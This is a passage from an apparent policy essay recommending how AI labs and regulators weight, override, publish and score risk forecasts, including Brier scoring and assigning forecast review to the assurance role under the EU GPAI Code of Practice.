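2. **State the weighting rule and the cut-off in advance.** "Equal weights unless confidential evidence explains most of the gap, and a test if the estimates fall on either side of 2%" is enough. Under Measure 1.1(2)(d) of the EU Code, signatories already describe whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects their decisions to go ahead. A lab could put its weighting rule there.

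3. **Publish the reasons for overriding the aggregate.** A lab that acts on 0.5% when the rule gives 1.75% should publish both numbers and say what evidence justifies the difference. If the evidence is confidential, a reviewer can confirm that it exists and say how much it should move a neutral forecaster. A regulator that overrides the aggregate owes the public the same explanation, since officials also have reasons to look tough or to avoid a fight with a large company.

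4. **Score every cycle.** Calculate Brier scores for the lab, the outside aggregate and the combined estimate, and score the overrides separately. If the overrides do worse than the numbers they replaced, the organisation should make fewer of them. Ten questions every four months would produce 30 a year. It would take more than three years to reach the hundred or so needed to detect a modest difference in accuracy, and longer if the questions are related, so the weights should change slowly.

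Someone also has to score past forecasts against what happened. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories to the Code must assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Scoring belongs with assurance, because the manager who owns the risk of a product launch shouldn't also decide whether last year's forecast of that risk was right.
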